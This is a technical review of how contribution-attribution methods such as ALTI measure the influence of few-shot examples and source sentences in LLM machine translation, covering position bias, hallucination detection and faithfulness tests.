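The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they account for most of its benefit when translating into Kalamang and all of it when translating into English. When Aycock and colleagues added word-by-word annotations to the parallel sentences, the score for translation into Kalamang rose to 33.7, close to the score with the whole book. Summing the token scores could still rank the explanations above the examples, because the explanations are more than four times as long.

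Neither study separates the two sides of an example. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*. They tested two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on translation between Javanese or Sundanese and either English or Indonesian, and filled the prompts with different kinds of text. Parallel examples gave the best results, and ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese gave by far the worst. But instructions and answers written only in Javanese or Sundanese did about as well as at least one of the two kinds of parallel examples (those paired with English and those paired with Indonesian).

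Text in a single language can therefore be nearly as useful as translated pairs, as in the experiment with the random German sentence. The poor results with web text suggest that the form or quality of the text also matters. The comparison somewhat favours the instruction data, because a parallel prompt of the same length contains about half as much Javanese or Sundanese.

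## Whether earlier examples really contribute more

In the 2024 study, each of the five examples in the prompt contributed less on average than the one before it. Either the models draw more on earlier examples, or ALTI's rollout step gives earlier text higher scores regardless of its effect on the translation. There is evidence that early tokens have extra influence in language models, but nobody has shown that earlier examples affect a translation more, and in one model the later examples had more effect.

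### The test of the order

A few prompts with very uneven contributions could produce an average staircase by themselves, so Zaranis and colleagues also checked the order within each prompt. For each K from 1 to 4, they counted the prompts in which the first K examples had the highest contributions, in falling order. The other examples could come in any order. If position made no difference, every order of N examples would be equally likely, and the chance of passing would be

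$$p_K = \frac{(N-K)!}{N!}.$$

| K | What a prompt with five examples has to show | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first example is highest | 20% |
| 2 | the first two are highest, in falling order | 5% |
| 3 | the first three are highest, in falling order | 1.7% |
| 4 | all five are in falling order | 0.8% |

All four models passed far more often than chance for every K. From German to English, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of prompts for LLAMA-2 and TOWER-MONO, the two models not trained on parallel text. The share was somewhat lower for TOWER and TOWERINSTRUCT. Results for the other translation directions were similar.

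Zaranis and colleagues conclude that the bias weakens later in the prompt because fewer prompts passed at higher values of K. But a prompt that passes at K = 4 also passes at 1, 2 and 3, so the pass rate could not have risen with K. A fairer test would take only the prompts in which the first example contributes most and count how often the second example comes next, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

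### Three checks

The first check was to shuffle the examples again. Measured contributions still fell from earlier to later examples in much the same way, for both German and Russian, so the pattern doesn't come from better examples happening to come first. It could still come from either the model or the measurement method, since either would produce higher contributions for whatever text comes early.

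For the second check, Zaranis and colleagues put a task description at the start of the prompt, such as "Translate the following text from German to English". If only position mattered, the description should have scored highest, but it scored well below the examples and the other parts in all four translation directions. Among the examples after it, earlier ones still contributed more than later ones.

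The third check tested whether a very relevant example could overcome the bias. They replaced the last example with a copy of the test sentence and its translation, so the model only had to copy the answer. This greatly reduced the bias in TOWER and TOWERINSTRUCT. In LLAMA-2 and TOWER-MONO, the first example still contributed the most far more often than expected by chance, although the tendency for earlier examples to contribute more almost disappeared among the others.

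Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the first examples also provide cues such as the language pair and the output format. But all five examples provide these cues, so even if the model takes them from the first, removing that example should do little harm.

### How rollout can produce the slope

Rollout, which multiplies the layers' contribution matrices, can produce a staircase even if attention gives every token the same weight. Take three tokens, each attending equally to itself and all earlier tokens, in a network without residual connections. Each layer has the matrix

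$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, each token contributes 1/3 to the vector at the third position. In the second layer, that position takes a third of its new vector from each of the three vectors below, which are now mixtures:

$$\tfrac13(1,0,0) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac{11}{18},\, \tfrac{5}{18},\, \tfrac{2}{18}\right).$$

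The first token is in all three mixtures, while the third is only in its own. The slope gets steeper with every layer:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for a token's contribution that covers any number of tokens and layers. With two layers and a long prompt, the contribution is proportional to ln(1/x), where x is the token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. If a prompt consists of five examples followed by the source sentence, all equally long, the examples contribute 47%, 23%, 15%, 9% and 5%, in order, whatever they contain.

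The source sentence gets the remaining 1%. But in TOWER, the source sentence contributes more than any part of the examples, so equal attention can't explain the whole pattern.

### The theorem for attention-only models

Attention doesn't have to be equal for this to happen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a causal model made only of attention layers, rollout eventually traces everything to the first token, whatever the text says. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the fraction of the vector at position $i$ that comes from token $j$ at depth $t$, then

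$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \quad (1 < j \le i),$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes one attention head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward networks or positional encodings (signals that mark each token's position). It also assumes that the matrices determining the attention weights stay below a fixed size, and that the products of the value matrices stay bounded as layers accumulate. These assumptions keep every permitted attention weight above some $\varepsilon > 0$. Because the first token can attend only to itself, each further layer shifts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other tokens' contribution to the first token, and none of it can shift back.

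The guarantee is weak for a real model. In a prompt of 400 tokens, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 1/400, because the last position divides its attention among all 400. Over 32 layers, the depth of LLAMA-2 7B, the fraction guaranteed to the first token is only about 8%, although the actual fraction could be much higher. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to ALTI, which includes residual connections and can set a contribution to exactly zero. In addition, LLAMA-2's first token is only the marker for the beginning of the text rather than part of an example.

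Wu and colleagues also analysed positional encodings, which often make attention favour nearby tokens. In one kind, each extra token of distance lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $m$. In a model with $t$ layers, the most influential token is then about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m = 0.1$ and 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens, so depth can outweigh the bias toward nearby tokens. The rotary encoding (RoPE) that LLAMA-2 uses has a similar but weaker effect.

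In their experiments, the bias also affected the model's answers. They trained small attention-only networks to find the right label in a list of eight labelled items. The right item was equally likely to be in any position during training, but the networks were more accurate when it came early, and adding layers increased the difference.

### Residual connections and measured influence

The residual connection counteracts the slope because it keeps part of each vector at its own position. If half of each vector in the three-token example comes through the residual connection, the contributions after two layers are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. They now form a U-shape, with the last token contributing most and the middle one least.

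Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, built this into rollout by replacing each layer's matrix $A^{(t)}$ with

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention in layer $t$. They estimated $\lambda_t$ from the sizes of the vectors that attention and the residual connection contribute. The resulting profiles were broad and often U-shaped. In theory, contributions in an infinitely deep model still collapse onto the first token if the weights $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite.

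They then compared these profiles with the measured influence of each token in 30 settings, pairing ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters with three collections of ordinary text. They measured influence mainly by the gradient of the predicted word's probability, averaged over many 256-token texts so that differences in content would largely cancel out.

| Rollout | Mean distance from measured influence |
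|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half residual | 0.60 |
| Measured weight in each layer | 0.09 |

A distance of 0.62 means that the contributions would have to move by an average of 62% of the text's length to match the measured profile. Giving attention a fixed weight of one half hardly helps, because a path through 32 layers still takes 16 attention steps on average, which is enough to lead most paths back to the start.

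The result did not depend on gradients. On one of the text collections, Herasimchyk and colleagues set each token's vector to zero and measured how much the logit of the predicted word changed. The mean distance was 0.10 with measured weights and 0.64 with attention alone. They also weakened or strengthened the attention output by 20% in six models. Their rollout correctly predicted whether the influence of the first and last tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to be certain.

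This is evidence that early tokens have some extra influence on predictions. Chowdhury found a similar U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, where training can't have caused it. The shape was almost the same without RoPE. After training, the U-shape remained, but with sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. The boundaries between few-shot examples might produce such peaks too.

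The results also give ALTI some indirect support. ALTI counts the residual connection at its actual size, so it is closer to the rollout with measured weights than to attention alone. For the five models with RoPE, Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated the attention contributions with a formula modelled on ALTI's.

But their tests didn't use translation prompts or LLAMA-2. They also show only that the average profile is realistic, not that the method finds the important example in a particular prompt. And a U-shape over tokens doesn't imply that each example contributes more than the next. A peak at the very beginning could raise the first example's total without making the third contribute more than the fourth.

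### Influence on the prediction

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object that attention rollout shows how attention distributes information, not how much each position contributes to the prediction. The objection also applies to ALTI, which replaces the attention weights with better estimates, because it too stops before the model chooses a word.

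They instead used layer conductance, a gradient method that measures how much the vector at each position in a given layer contributes to the next word's logit. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that the same words appeared in every position. They tested four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. The contribution profiles hardly changed between texts, or even when the words were scrambled, so they reflect position rather than meaning.

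Recent positions received the largest share of the total. In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions received about 30% to 40%, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. Their share grew with depth until the last word received almost all of the total in the final layer. In Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, the first two positions received more than 25% in the early layers, but their share then fell.

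The last word's growing share doesn't contradict ALTI, because by the final layer the vector at that word contains information from the whole text, and layer conductance doesn't trace this information back to the words it came from. The early layers are more relevant because each vector there still consists mostly of the word at its own position. In those layers, Rahimi and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the first words. But ten words are far fewer than a few-shot prompt contains, and with 50-word windows the middle positions lost more of their importance.

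### Effects on translation

Changing the examples in a prompt gives more direct evidence about translation. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test on XGLM-7.5B with eight examples. The researchers reversed the translation direction of either the earliest or the latest examples, so that a German-to-English prompt contained some pairs with the English sentence first, and then measured BLEU.

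| Examples reversed | German to English, earliest | German to English, latest | English to German, earliest | English to German, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.37 | 37.37 | 26.49 | 26.49 |
| 1 | 37.74 | 36.05 | 26.75 | 23.96 |
| 4 | 36.60 | 35.18 | 26.23 | 22.17 |
| 6 | 30.49 | 20.71 | 22.42 | 8.73 |

Reversing the last examples hurt translation more than reversing the first ones in every case, the opposite of what the staircase would suggest. This is also evidence against the idea that the model gets the language pair mainly from the first examples. When the last six examples were reversed, the two correct ones at the start were not enough to keep the model translating properly. When the first six were reversed instead, the two correct ones at the end preserved most of the quality.

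However, XGLM is a different model. Reversed examples, like jumbled ones, also give it a wrong pattern to continue, which may be especially harmful just before the source sentence.

Studies that reorder intact examples avoid this problem. If earlier examples had much more effect, putting the most useful one first should help. *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) found no significant difference between placing the examples most similar to the source sentence closest to it and placing them furthest from it.

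*An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash translating from English into five languages, including Ladin and Mauritian Creole. In the tests with five examples, the most similar one came first, last or in a random position. For each language, the scores for these three orders differed by at most 0.5 points on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. With a single example, where there is nothing to reorder, the scores still differed by up to 0.4 points, so the effect of order was about as small as the variation between runs.

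These results give no reason to put the best example first, but they don't show that all positions have equal effects. Position might change which words the model chooses without changing average quality, and the most similar example may not have been much more useful than the others.

### Weighing the evidence

The task description's low score is weaker evidence against a purely positional explanation than it seems, because the description is short and scores are summed over tokens. Suppose a 10-token description comes before six stretches of 50 tokens each. In the two-layer model with equal attention, the description gets 14% and the first example 37%, even though each token of the description scores almost twice as much as a token of the example. But this model gives the description about the same score as the third example, whereas Zaranis and colleagues found that it scored well below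 all the examples, so length explains part of its low score but probably not all of it.

The other evidence against a purely positional explanation is stronger. The copied test sentence weakened the bias, so the scores depend partly on content. Training on parallel text also weakened it, and a difference in architecture can't explain this because TOWER and TOWER-MONO have the same architecture.

Most likely, causal attention raises ALTI's scores for early text, some of this increase reflects real influence, and training and relevance change its size. This is an inference from separate studies. Zaranis and colleagues attribute the bias to the models but did not measure how much of it comes from rollout. It remains unknown whether earlier examples affect LLAMA-2's or TOWER's translations more than later ones do.

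### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could show whether earlier examples really contribute more by measuring the examples' contributions and their effects on the translation using the same prompts. It would arrange each set of five examples in five orders, so that every example occupies every position once. For each prompt, it would use ALTI to calculate each example's total contribution and its contribution per token, and would report the beginning-of-text marker separately.

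Erasure would then measure how much each example changes the probability of one fixed translation. Because the examples overlap, each effect would be an exact Shapley value calculated from all 32 combinations of examples, rather than from a single removal. Repeating this for five orders would take 160 runs per sentence, and the average for each position would no longer depend on which example was there.

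| ALTI score per token | Effect by erasure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls from first to last | falls too | earlier examples really matter more |
| falls from first to last | about equal | the slope shows how information flows, not what changes the translation |
| falls from first to last | rises | later examples matter more, and ALTI's ranking is misleading as a guide to effect |
| about equal | about equal | the original slope came from unequal lengths or from the marker |

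Running ALTI on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the earlier examples' higher contribution comes from the architecture alone. Testing a task description as long as an example would show whether the original description scored low because of its content or its length.

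## Low source contribution as a sign of hallucination

A hallucinated translation is largely unrelated to its source sentence, so the source should contribute little to it. In encoder-decoder systems, low source contribution identifies translations that are entirely unrelated to the source, but it detects partial hallucinations less well. With few-shot prompts, it worked well for TOWER but no better than chance for LLAMA-2.

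### Evidence from encoder-decoder systems

Ferrando and colleagues first tried this on hallucinations that they provoked by inserting an unknown-word marker into the target prefix of a German-English system. If a translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the marker and at most 3 with it, they counted the second version as a hallucination. Using ALTI+, the encoder-decoder version of ALTI, they found that the system largely ignored the source sentence when it hallucinated. But a disturbed prefix might lower the source contribution by itself, so natural hallucinations could look different.

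*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to test natural hallucinations. It used 3,415 professionally annotated German-English translations, 323 of which were hallucinations. Some were fully detached, meaning that nothing in them came from the source, while others were only partly detached or repeated the same phrase.

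They measured how well each detector separates hallucinations from other translations with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For source contribution, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores lower than a randomly chosen other translation. With $n$ hallucinations, $m$ other translations and source contributions $s$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_{\text{hallucination}} < s_{\text{other}}}{n \cdot m}.$$

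Random guessing scores 50%, and a detector that ranks every hallucination below every other translation scores 100%. The last column of the table gives precision, the percentage of alarms that are correct, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the fully detached cases.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | 84.9 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
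| Log-probability of the translation | 83.0 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

The average log-probability per token measures how confident the system was in its own translation. LaBSE, a separate model, compares the meanings of sentences in different languages, and COMET-QE estimates translation quality.

Source contribution was twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached hallucinations, and almost as precise as LaBSE, but it was hardly better than log-probability at detecting hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because source contribution is averaged over all the words, so the correct part of a translation can hide the invented part.

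*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) looks for patterns in the relative contributions of individual tokens. A small hallucination detector based on these patterns beat classifiers built on quality estimation or large pre-trained models when tested on human-annotated English-Chinese and German-English translations.

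### More languages

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold. Professional translators annotated 144 to 197 translations per direction, all from a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation system for 200 languages. The scores below extend AUROC to several degrees of severity and are averages over all directions.

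| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Induced hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Source contribution | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Source contribution did best on the induced hallucinations and worst on the natural ones. The researchers induced hallucinations by reducing the output of cross-attention, which carries information from the source into the decoder, to 30% of its normal size. This probably favours a method that tracks that flow, and the same objection applies to other tests that induce hallucinations by cutting the model off from its source.

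One of the annotated translations shows that a partial hallucination can occur without a low source contribution. The system translated "Bye," into Spanish as "Hasta luego, amigo", adding the word "amigo" ("friend"), which has no counterpart in the source. The source contribution was 0.58, the same as for a correct translation of "Jeez". When the system turned a timestamp into an unrelated sentence about social security, the source contribution was only 0.23.

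Contributions were more useful for finding individual hallucinated words, where they outperformed log-probability, and combining the two worked better still. For whole sentences, the most reliable detector overall was BLASER 2.0-QE, a separate model that estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning. Several other external models, including LaBSE, did much worse on languages with little training data, whereas detectors that use the translation system's internals declined less.

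Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, used source contribution to count hallucinations in over 100 translation directions. For each model, they set the threshold for flagging a translation at the lowest 0.02% of scores on languages with plenty of training data. They then excluded from the count any flagged translation that LaBSE or a quality-estimation model rated highly, and used a separate rule to find repetitive hallucinations.

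By this count, the three M2M-100 models, a family of multilingual translation systems, hallucinated in an average of 11% to 15% of translations between English and languages with little training data. For languages with the most data, the rate was at most 0.025%. A few translation directions with very high rates raised the averages for the low-data languages, whose medians were only about 1% to 3%. These figures do not test the detector, because its output was used in deciding what counted as a hallucination.

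The source contributes less when these models translate out of English, so a threshold that works for one direction may flag too many translations in another.

### How examples weaken the sign

In a few-shot prompt, a low source share can also mean that the model made good use of an example. Suppose one example translates "Wo ist der Bahnhof?" as "Where is the station?" and the source sentence is "Wo ist der Fahrstuhl?". The model can take "Where is the" from the example and need the source mainly for "lift", so the source may contribute little even though the translation is correct.

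Zaranis and colleagues describe two prompts whose examples were similar in meaning to the source sentence. At the start of the translation, the source contributed less than the examples. Its contribution then rose to the usual level, and both TOWER and LLAMA-2 translated correctly. A detector that used only the first few words would have wrongly flagged these translations as hallucinations.

The source's share also tends to fall with each added example, so a threshold chosen for one-example prompts would probably flag far too many translations from five-example prompts.

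### The test on TOWER and LLAMA-2

To test how well low source contribution still indicates hallucination, Zaranis and colleagues used LLAMA-3-70B-INSTRUCT, a larger language model, to classify the translations as having no, small, partial or full hallucination. They counted only full hallucinations and found 71 across the four models and four translation directions, or about 0.4% of the translations. They calculated AUROC only for the three combinations of model and direction with enough cases. The other thirteen had five or fewer each.

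| Model and direction | Hallucinations | Translations | AUROC | Other translations scoring lower than a hallucination, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOWER, German to English | 11 | 1,021 | 97.3 | 27 |
| TOWER, English to Russian | 10 | 1,107 | 88.7 | 124 |
| LLAMA-2, English to Russian | 23 | 1,107 | 52.3 | 517 |

The last column follows from the AUROC. For TOWER from German to English, 2.7% of the pairs are in the wrong order, and 2.7% of the 1,010 other translations is about 27. Someone who read TOWER's translations from lowest to highest source contribution would therefore pass about 27 others, on average, before reaching a given hallucination. With LLAMA-2, they would pass about half of all the translations, as in a random order.

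### Copies of the examples

The difference between the models seems to come from the kind of hallucination each produced. TOWER's were usually copies of an example's translation, and LLAMA-2's were not. According to Zaranis and colleagues, low source contribution predicts exact copies particularly well. TOWER's translation about parks, given for a sentence about tyres, was an exact copy and had a source-to-example ratio of about 0.25.

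The tyre sentence also shows how contributions change as a model copies an example. In TOWER, the first example's contribution rose steeply during the translation and the source's fell, while LLAMA-2's contributions followed their usual pattern and its translation was correct. In another prompt, the source at first contributed less than the first example's source side in both models. TOWER then copied the example, and the two contributions changed as they had for the tyre sentence, but LLAMA-2's returned to their usual pattern and it translated correctly. A change in contributions during the translation may therefore be a better sign of hallucination than their level at the start, although the study did not test whether it could be used to detect hallucinations.

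Exact copies are easy to find without attribution. A program can compare the output with the five example translations and flag a match whose source sentence is different. This needs no access to the model's internals and takes almost no computing time. Source contribution would be more valuable if it also caught loose copies or other kinds of detached translation, but the LLAMA-2 result gives little reason to expect it to catch the other kinds.

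Some hallucinations may depend heavily on the source. If a model responds to "Wo ist der Fahrstuhl?" with "On the ground floor", it has answered the question instead of translating it. When Guerreiro and colleagues gave ChatGPT slightly altered source sentences, its hallucinations included text in the wrong language, extra text and explanations of why it could not translate. They did not measure source contributions, but a model has to use the source to some extent to produce such an answer or explanation, so there is no reason to expect a very low source contribution.

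The simpler detectors might rank differently on few-shot translations than they did on older systems. A model may assign a very high probability to a sentence it copies from the prompt, so log-probability could miss the error. LaBSE should detect the mismatch between a sentence about parks and one about tyres. Zaranis and colleagues report no comparison between source contribution and these detectors, so it is unclear whether it adds anything to them.

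### Few cases and automatic labels

The AUROC values are uncertain because there are so few hallucinations. A standard approximation, itself rough with ten or eleven cases, gives 95% ranges of about 91 to 100 for TOWER from German to English, 75 to 100 for TOWER from English to Russian, and 40 to 64 for LLAMA-2. The gap between TOWER's two directions could easily be due to chance, but the gap between TOWER and LLAMA-2 from English to Russian probably isn't.

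One missed hallucination can change the AUROC by several points. If LLAMA-3 overlooked a twelfth hallucination in TOWER's German-English translations, with a source contribution in the middle of the range, counting it would lower the AUROC from 97.3 to about 93.

Zaranis and colleagues chose LLAMA-3 to label the translations because earlier work had found it as good as or better than previous detectors. Its errors may still make source contribution look like a better detector than it is. A fluent translation that drifts from its source is harder to recognise than a copy about an unrelated subject. If LLAMA-3 missed more of these fluent translations than copies, copies would make up too large a share of the labelled hallucinations, and the AUROC for TOWER would be too high.

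### Why most alarms would be false

Because hallucinations are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of other translations. Among TOWER's 1,021 German-English translations, it would catch about 10 of the 11 hallucinations and flag about 50 of the 1,010 others, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

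In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of translations are hallucinations, the detector catches a fraction $r$ of them and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half the alarms on TOWER's translations to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%.

The choice of translations can greatly affect a test's results. The 2022 test by Dale and colleagues used 3,415 translations that earlier researchers had selected from a pool of 1.8 million because at least one of ten methods had flagged them as suspicious. The same hypothetical rates give very different results for this selection and for the full pool.

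| Translations | Known hallucinations | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious selection | 323 of 3,415 | about two in three |
| TOWER, German to English | 11 of 1,021 | one in six |
| Whole pool | 323 of 1.8 million | one in about 310 |

The pool may contain hallucinations that none of the ten methods flagged, so the last figure could be somewhat too low. Even so, the 67.4% precision measured on the selection would not hold in ordinary use.

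False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little compute. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternative translations of each of 200 sentences by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one with the highest source contribution. Human annotators judged 49% of the results correct, compared with 20% of the original translations. Choosing by LaBSE instead gave 56%.

### Raising attention to the source

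If low source contribution causes bad translations, making the model use the source more should improve them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Paying More Attention to Source Context* by having the conversational model LLaMA2-7b-chat translate between English and either Chinese or German. They used prompts without examples and a modified version of ALTI, so the contributions they measured are not comparable with those in the 2024 few-shot study.

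In one case, the model had to translate a Chinese sentence asking someone to say sorry sincerely. It wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The word "Sorry" contributed strongly to almost every later word, while the corresponding source words contributed little.

At each step, Zhang and colleagues found the source token that contributed most and strengthened attention to it and its neighbours. They tested this on about 1,000 sentences per direction. The table gives COMET scores, including those for an ordinary prompt with eight random examples.

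| Direction | No examples | No examples, more attention to the source | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 77.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| English to German | 60.6 | 63.3 | 74.2 |
| Chinese to English | 74.3 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| English to Chinese | 42.8 | 57.0 | 73.1 |

More attention to the source improved translation in every language direction. Among 100 especially poor translations that annotators examined, the number with hallucinations, omissions or added text fell from 64 to 25. Measured source contributions also rose, at least early in the translation.

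But this does not show that low contribution caused the original errors. Zhang and colleagues chose the test sentences because the source contributed little compared with the target prefix, and they chose the 100 poor translations because their meaning was far from the source. Almost any change to the model might improve some of its worst outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues found that sampling again from ChatGPT corrected the vast majority of its hallucinations on altered sentences. A fairer test would also strengthen attention to another part of the prompt by the same amount, and would include hallucinations with normal source contributions. If low contribution is the cause, more attention to the source should help mainly when the contribution was low.

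On ordinary test sentences, the change made almost no difference. On the WMT22 test set, COMET rose from 74.4 to 74.5 for English to German and stayed at 77.4 for Chinese to English. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unfaithful translations being rare in such data.

The eight examples helped more than the extra attention in all four directions, even though examples can reduce the source's share of the contribution. The prompt with examples also had a different format, which may have made the chat model less likely to reply instead of translating. Either way, a prompt can improve translations without increasing the source's share.

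## Whether contribution scores explain the output

A contribution score is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. A score can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose "lift" in the second example scores highly for the translation "Where is the lift?". Most readers would accept this as the reason the model chose that word. But if the model also writes "lift" without that example, the example did not determine the choice.

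Some common tests measure only plausibility. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* that researchers have often used word alignments as a stand-in for it. ALTI matched human alignments better than attention weights did, so its scores agree better with people's judgement of which words correspond, but the model could still have relied on other words.

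### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI's faithfulness on text classifiers with two measures based on deletion. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are missing. Sufficiency is the average fall when only those tokens remain. If $f(x)$ is the probability for the full text and $r_k$ is the top $k$% of tokens,

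$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big[f(x) - f(r_k)\big],$$

with $B = \{0, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$. A faithful method should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. Here is an invented example for a review that the classifier considers negative with a probability of 0.90:

| Top-scoring tokens | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
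|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The falls in the middle column add up to 1.6, so comprehensiveness is 1.6/6 = 0.27. Those in the last column add up to 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.8/6 = 0.13.

ALTI had the best or equal best score on both measures for every model and dataset that Ferrando and colleagues report. These are some of the results for BERT, on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on longer reviews (IMDB):

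| Method | Comp., SST-2 | Suff., SST-2 | Comp., IMDB | Suff., IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.192 | 0.052 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |

Gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector.

Tests that delete words can favour scoring methods that also delete words. Deleting a word may change the classifier's output only because the remaining text is unnatural. The word then gets a high erasure score, and the test appears to confirm that score because it makes the same deletion. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Zaman and Belinkov that found this advantage, and they compared ALTI with gradient and attention methods but not with erasure.

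ALTI deletes nothing, so it does not benefit from this circularity. Its results are evidence that a measure of information mixing can also predict effects on the output, at least in classifiers.

The same test would be less informative for few-shot translation. Without the source sentence, almost any translation becomes improbable. A method that always ranked the source tokens first would therefore get a high comprehensiveness score, even if it ranked the examples at random. A useful version would delete tokens only from the examples.

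### A test with one decisive example

In an ordinary few-shot prompt, nobody knows in advance which example matters most. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with tasks in which one example shows which rule applies. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. A third example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give this example a high score.

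They built five ambiguous tasks like this one, plus a simple recall task in which the prompt contains the answer. Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in the prompt. The decisive example could be in any position except the first. They tested six models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B, the base of every model in the 2024 translation study. They fine-tuned nearly all the models to solve each task, then analysed only correct answers.

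Ye and colleagues tested four attribution methods: erasure, gradient norm, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients. They did not test ALTI. For erasure, they blocked all attention to an example, which kept the other examples in their positions. They counted how often the decisive example had the highest score. They also counted how often it was among the top two, since a model has to compare it with at least one other example to find the rule. With ten examples, guessing would succeed 10% of the time on the first count and 20% on the second.

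Erasure generally did best, partly because the tasks become ambiguous when the decisive example is missing. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours erasure. Even so, erasure often failed. The table shows its results for Gemma-2-2B with ten examples, and how often the model was right without the decisive example when rule A was the correct rule.

| Rule A or rule B | Right without the decisive example, rule A correct | Decisive example ranked first by erasure | In the top two |
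|---|---|---|---|
| Third letter or odd one out | 98.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb or type of object | 100.0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Verb form or article | 98.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's default rules. In three of the tasks, the model almost always followed rule A when the examples left the choice open. When rule A was also correct, removing the decisive example changed little, so erasure could not identify it. Each rule was correct in half of the questions. If erasure always succeeded in one half and guessed in the other, it would rank the decisive example first 55% of the time and in the top two 60% of the time, close to the results for these three tasks. This explanation fits the last task less well, because the model's default was weaker there but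 erasure was no more accurate.

These failures may not be errors. If the model would have given the same answer without the example, a low erasure score correctly shows that it did not need it. The task's design determines which example a careful reasoner would need, but not what this model used. The benchmark therefore comes close to testing faithfulness but does not fully separate it from plausibility.

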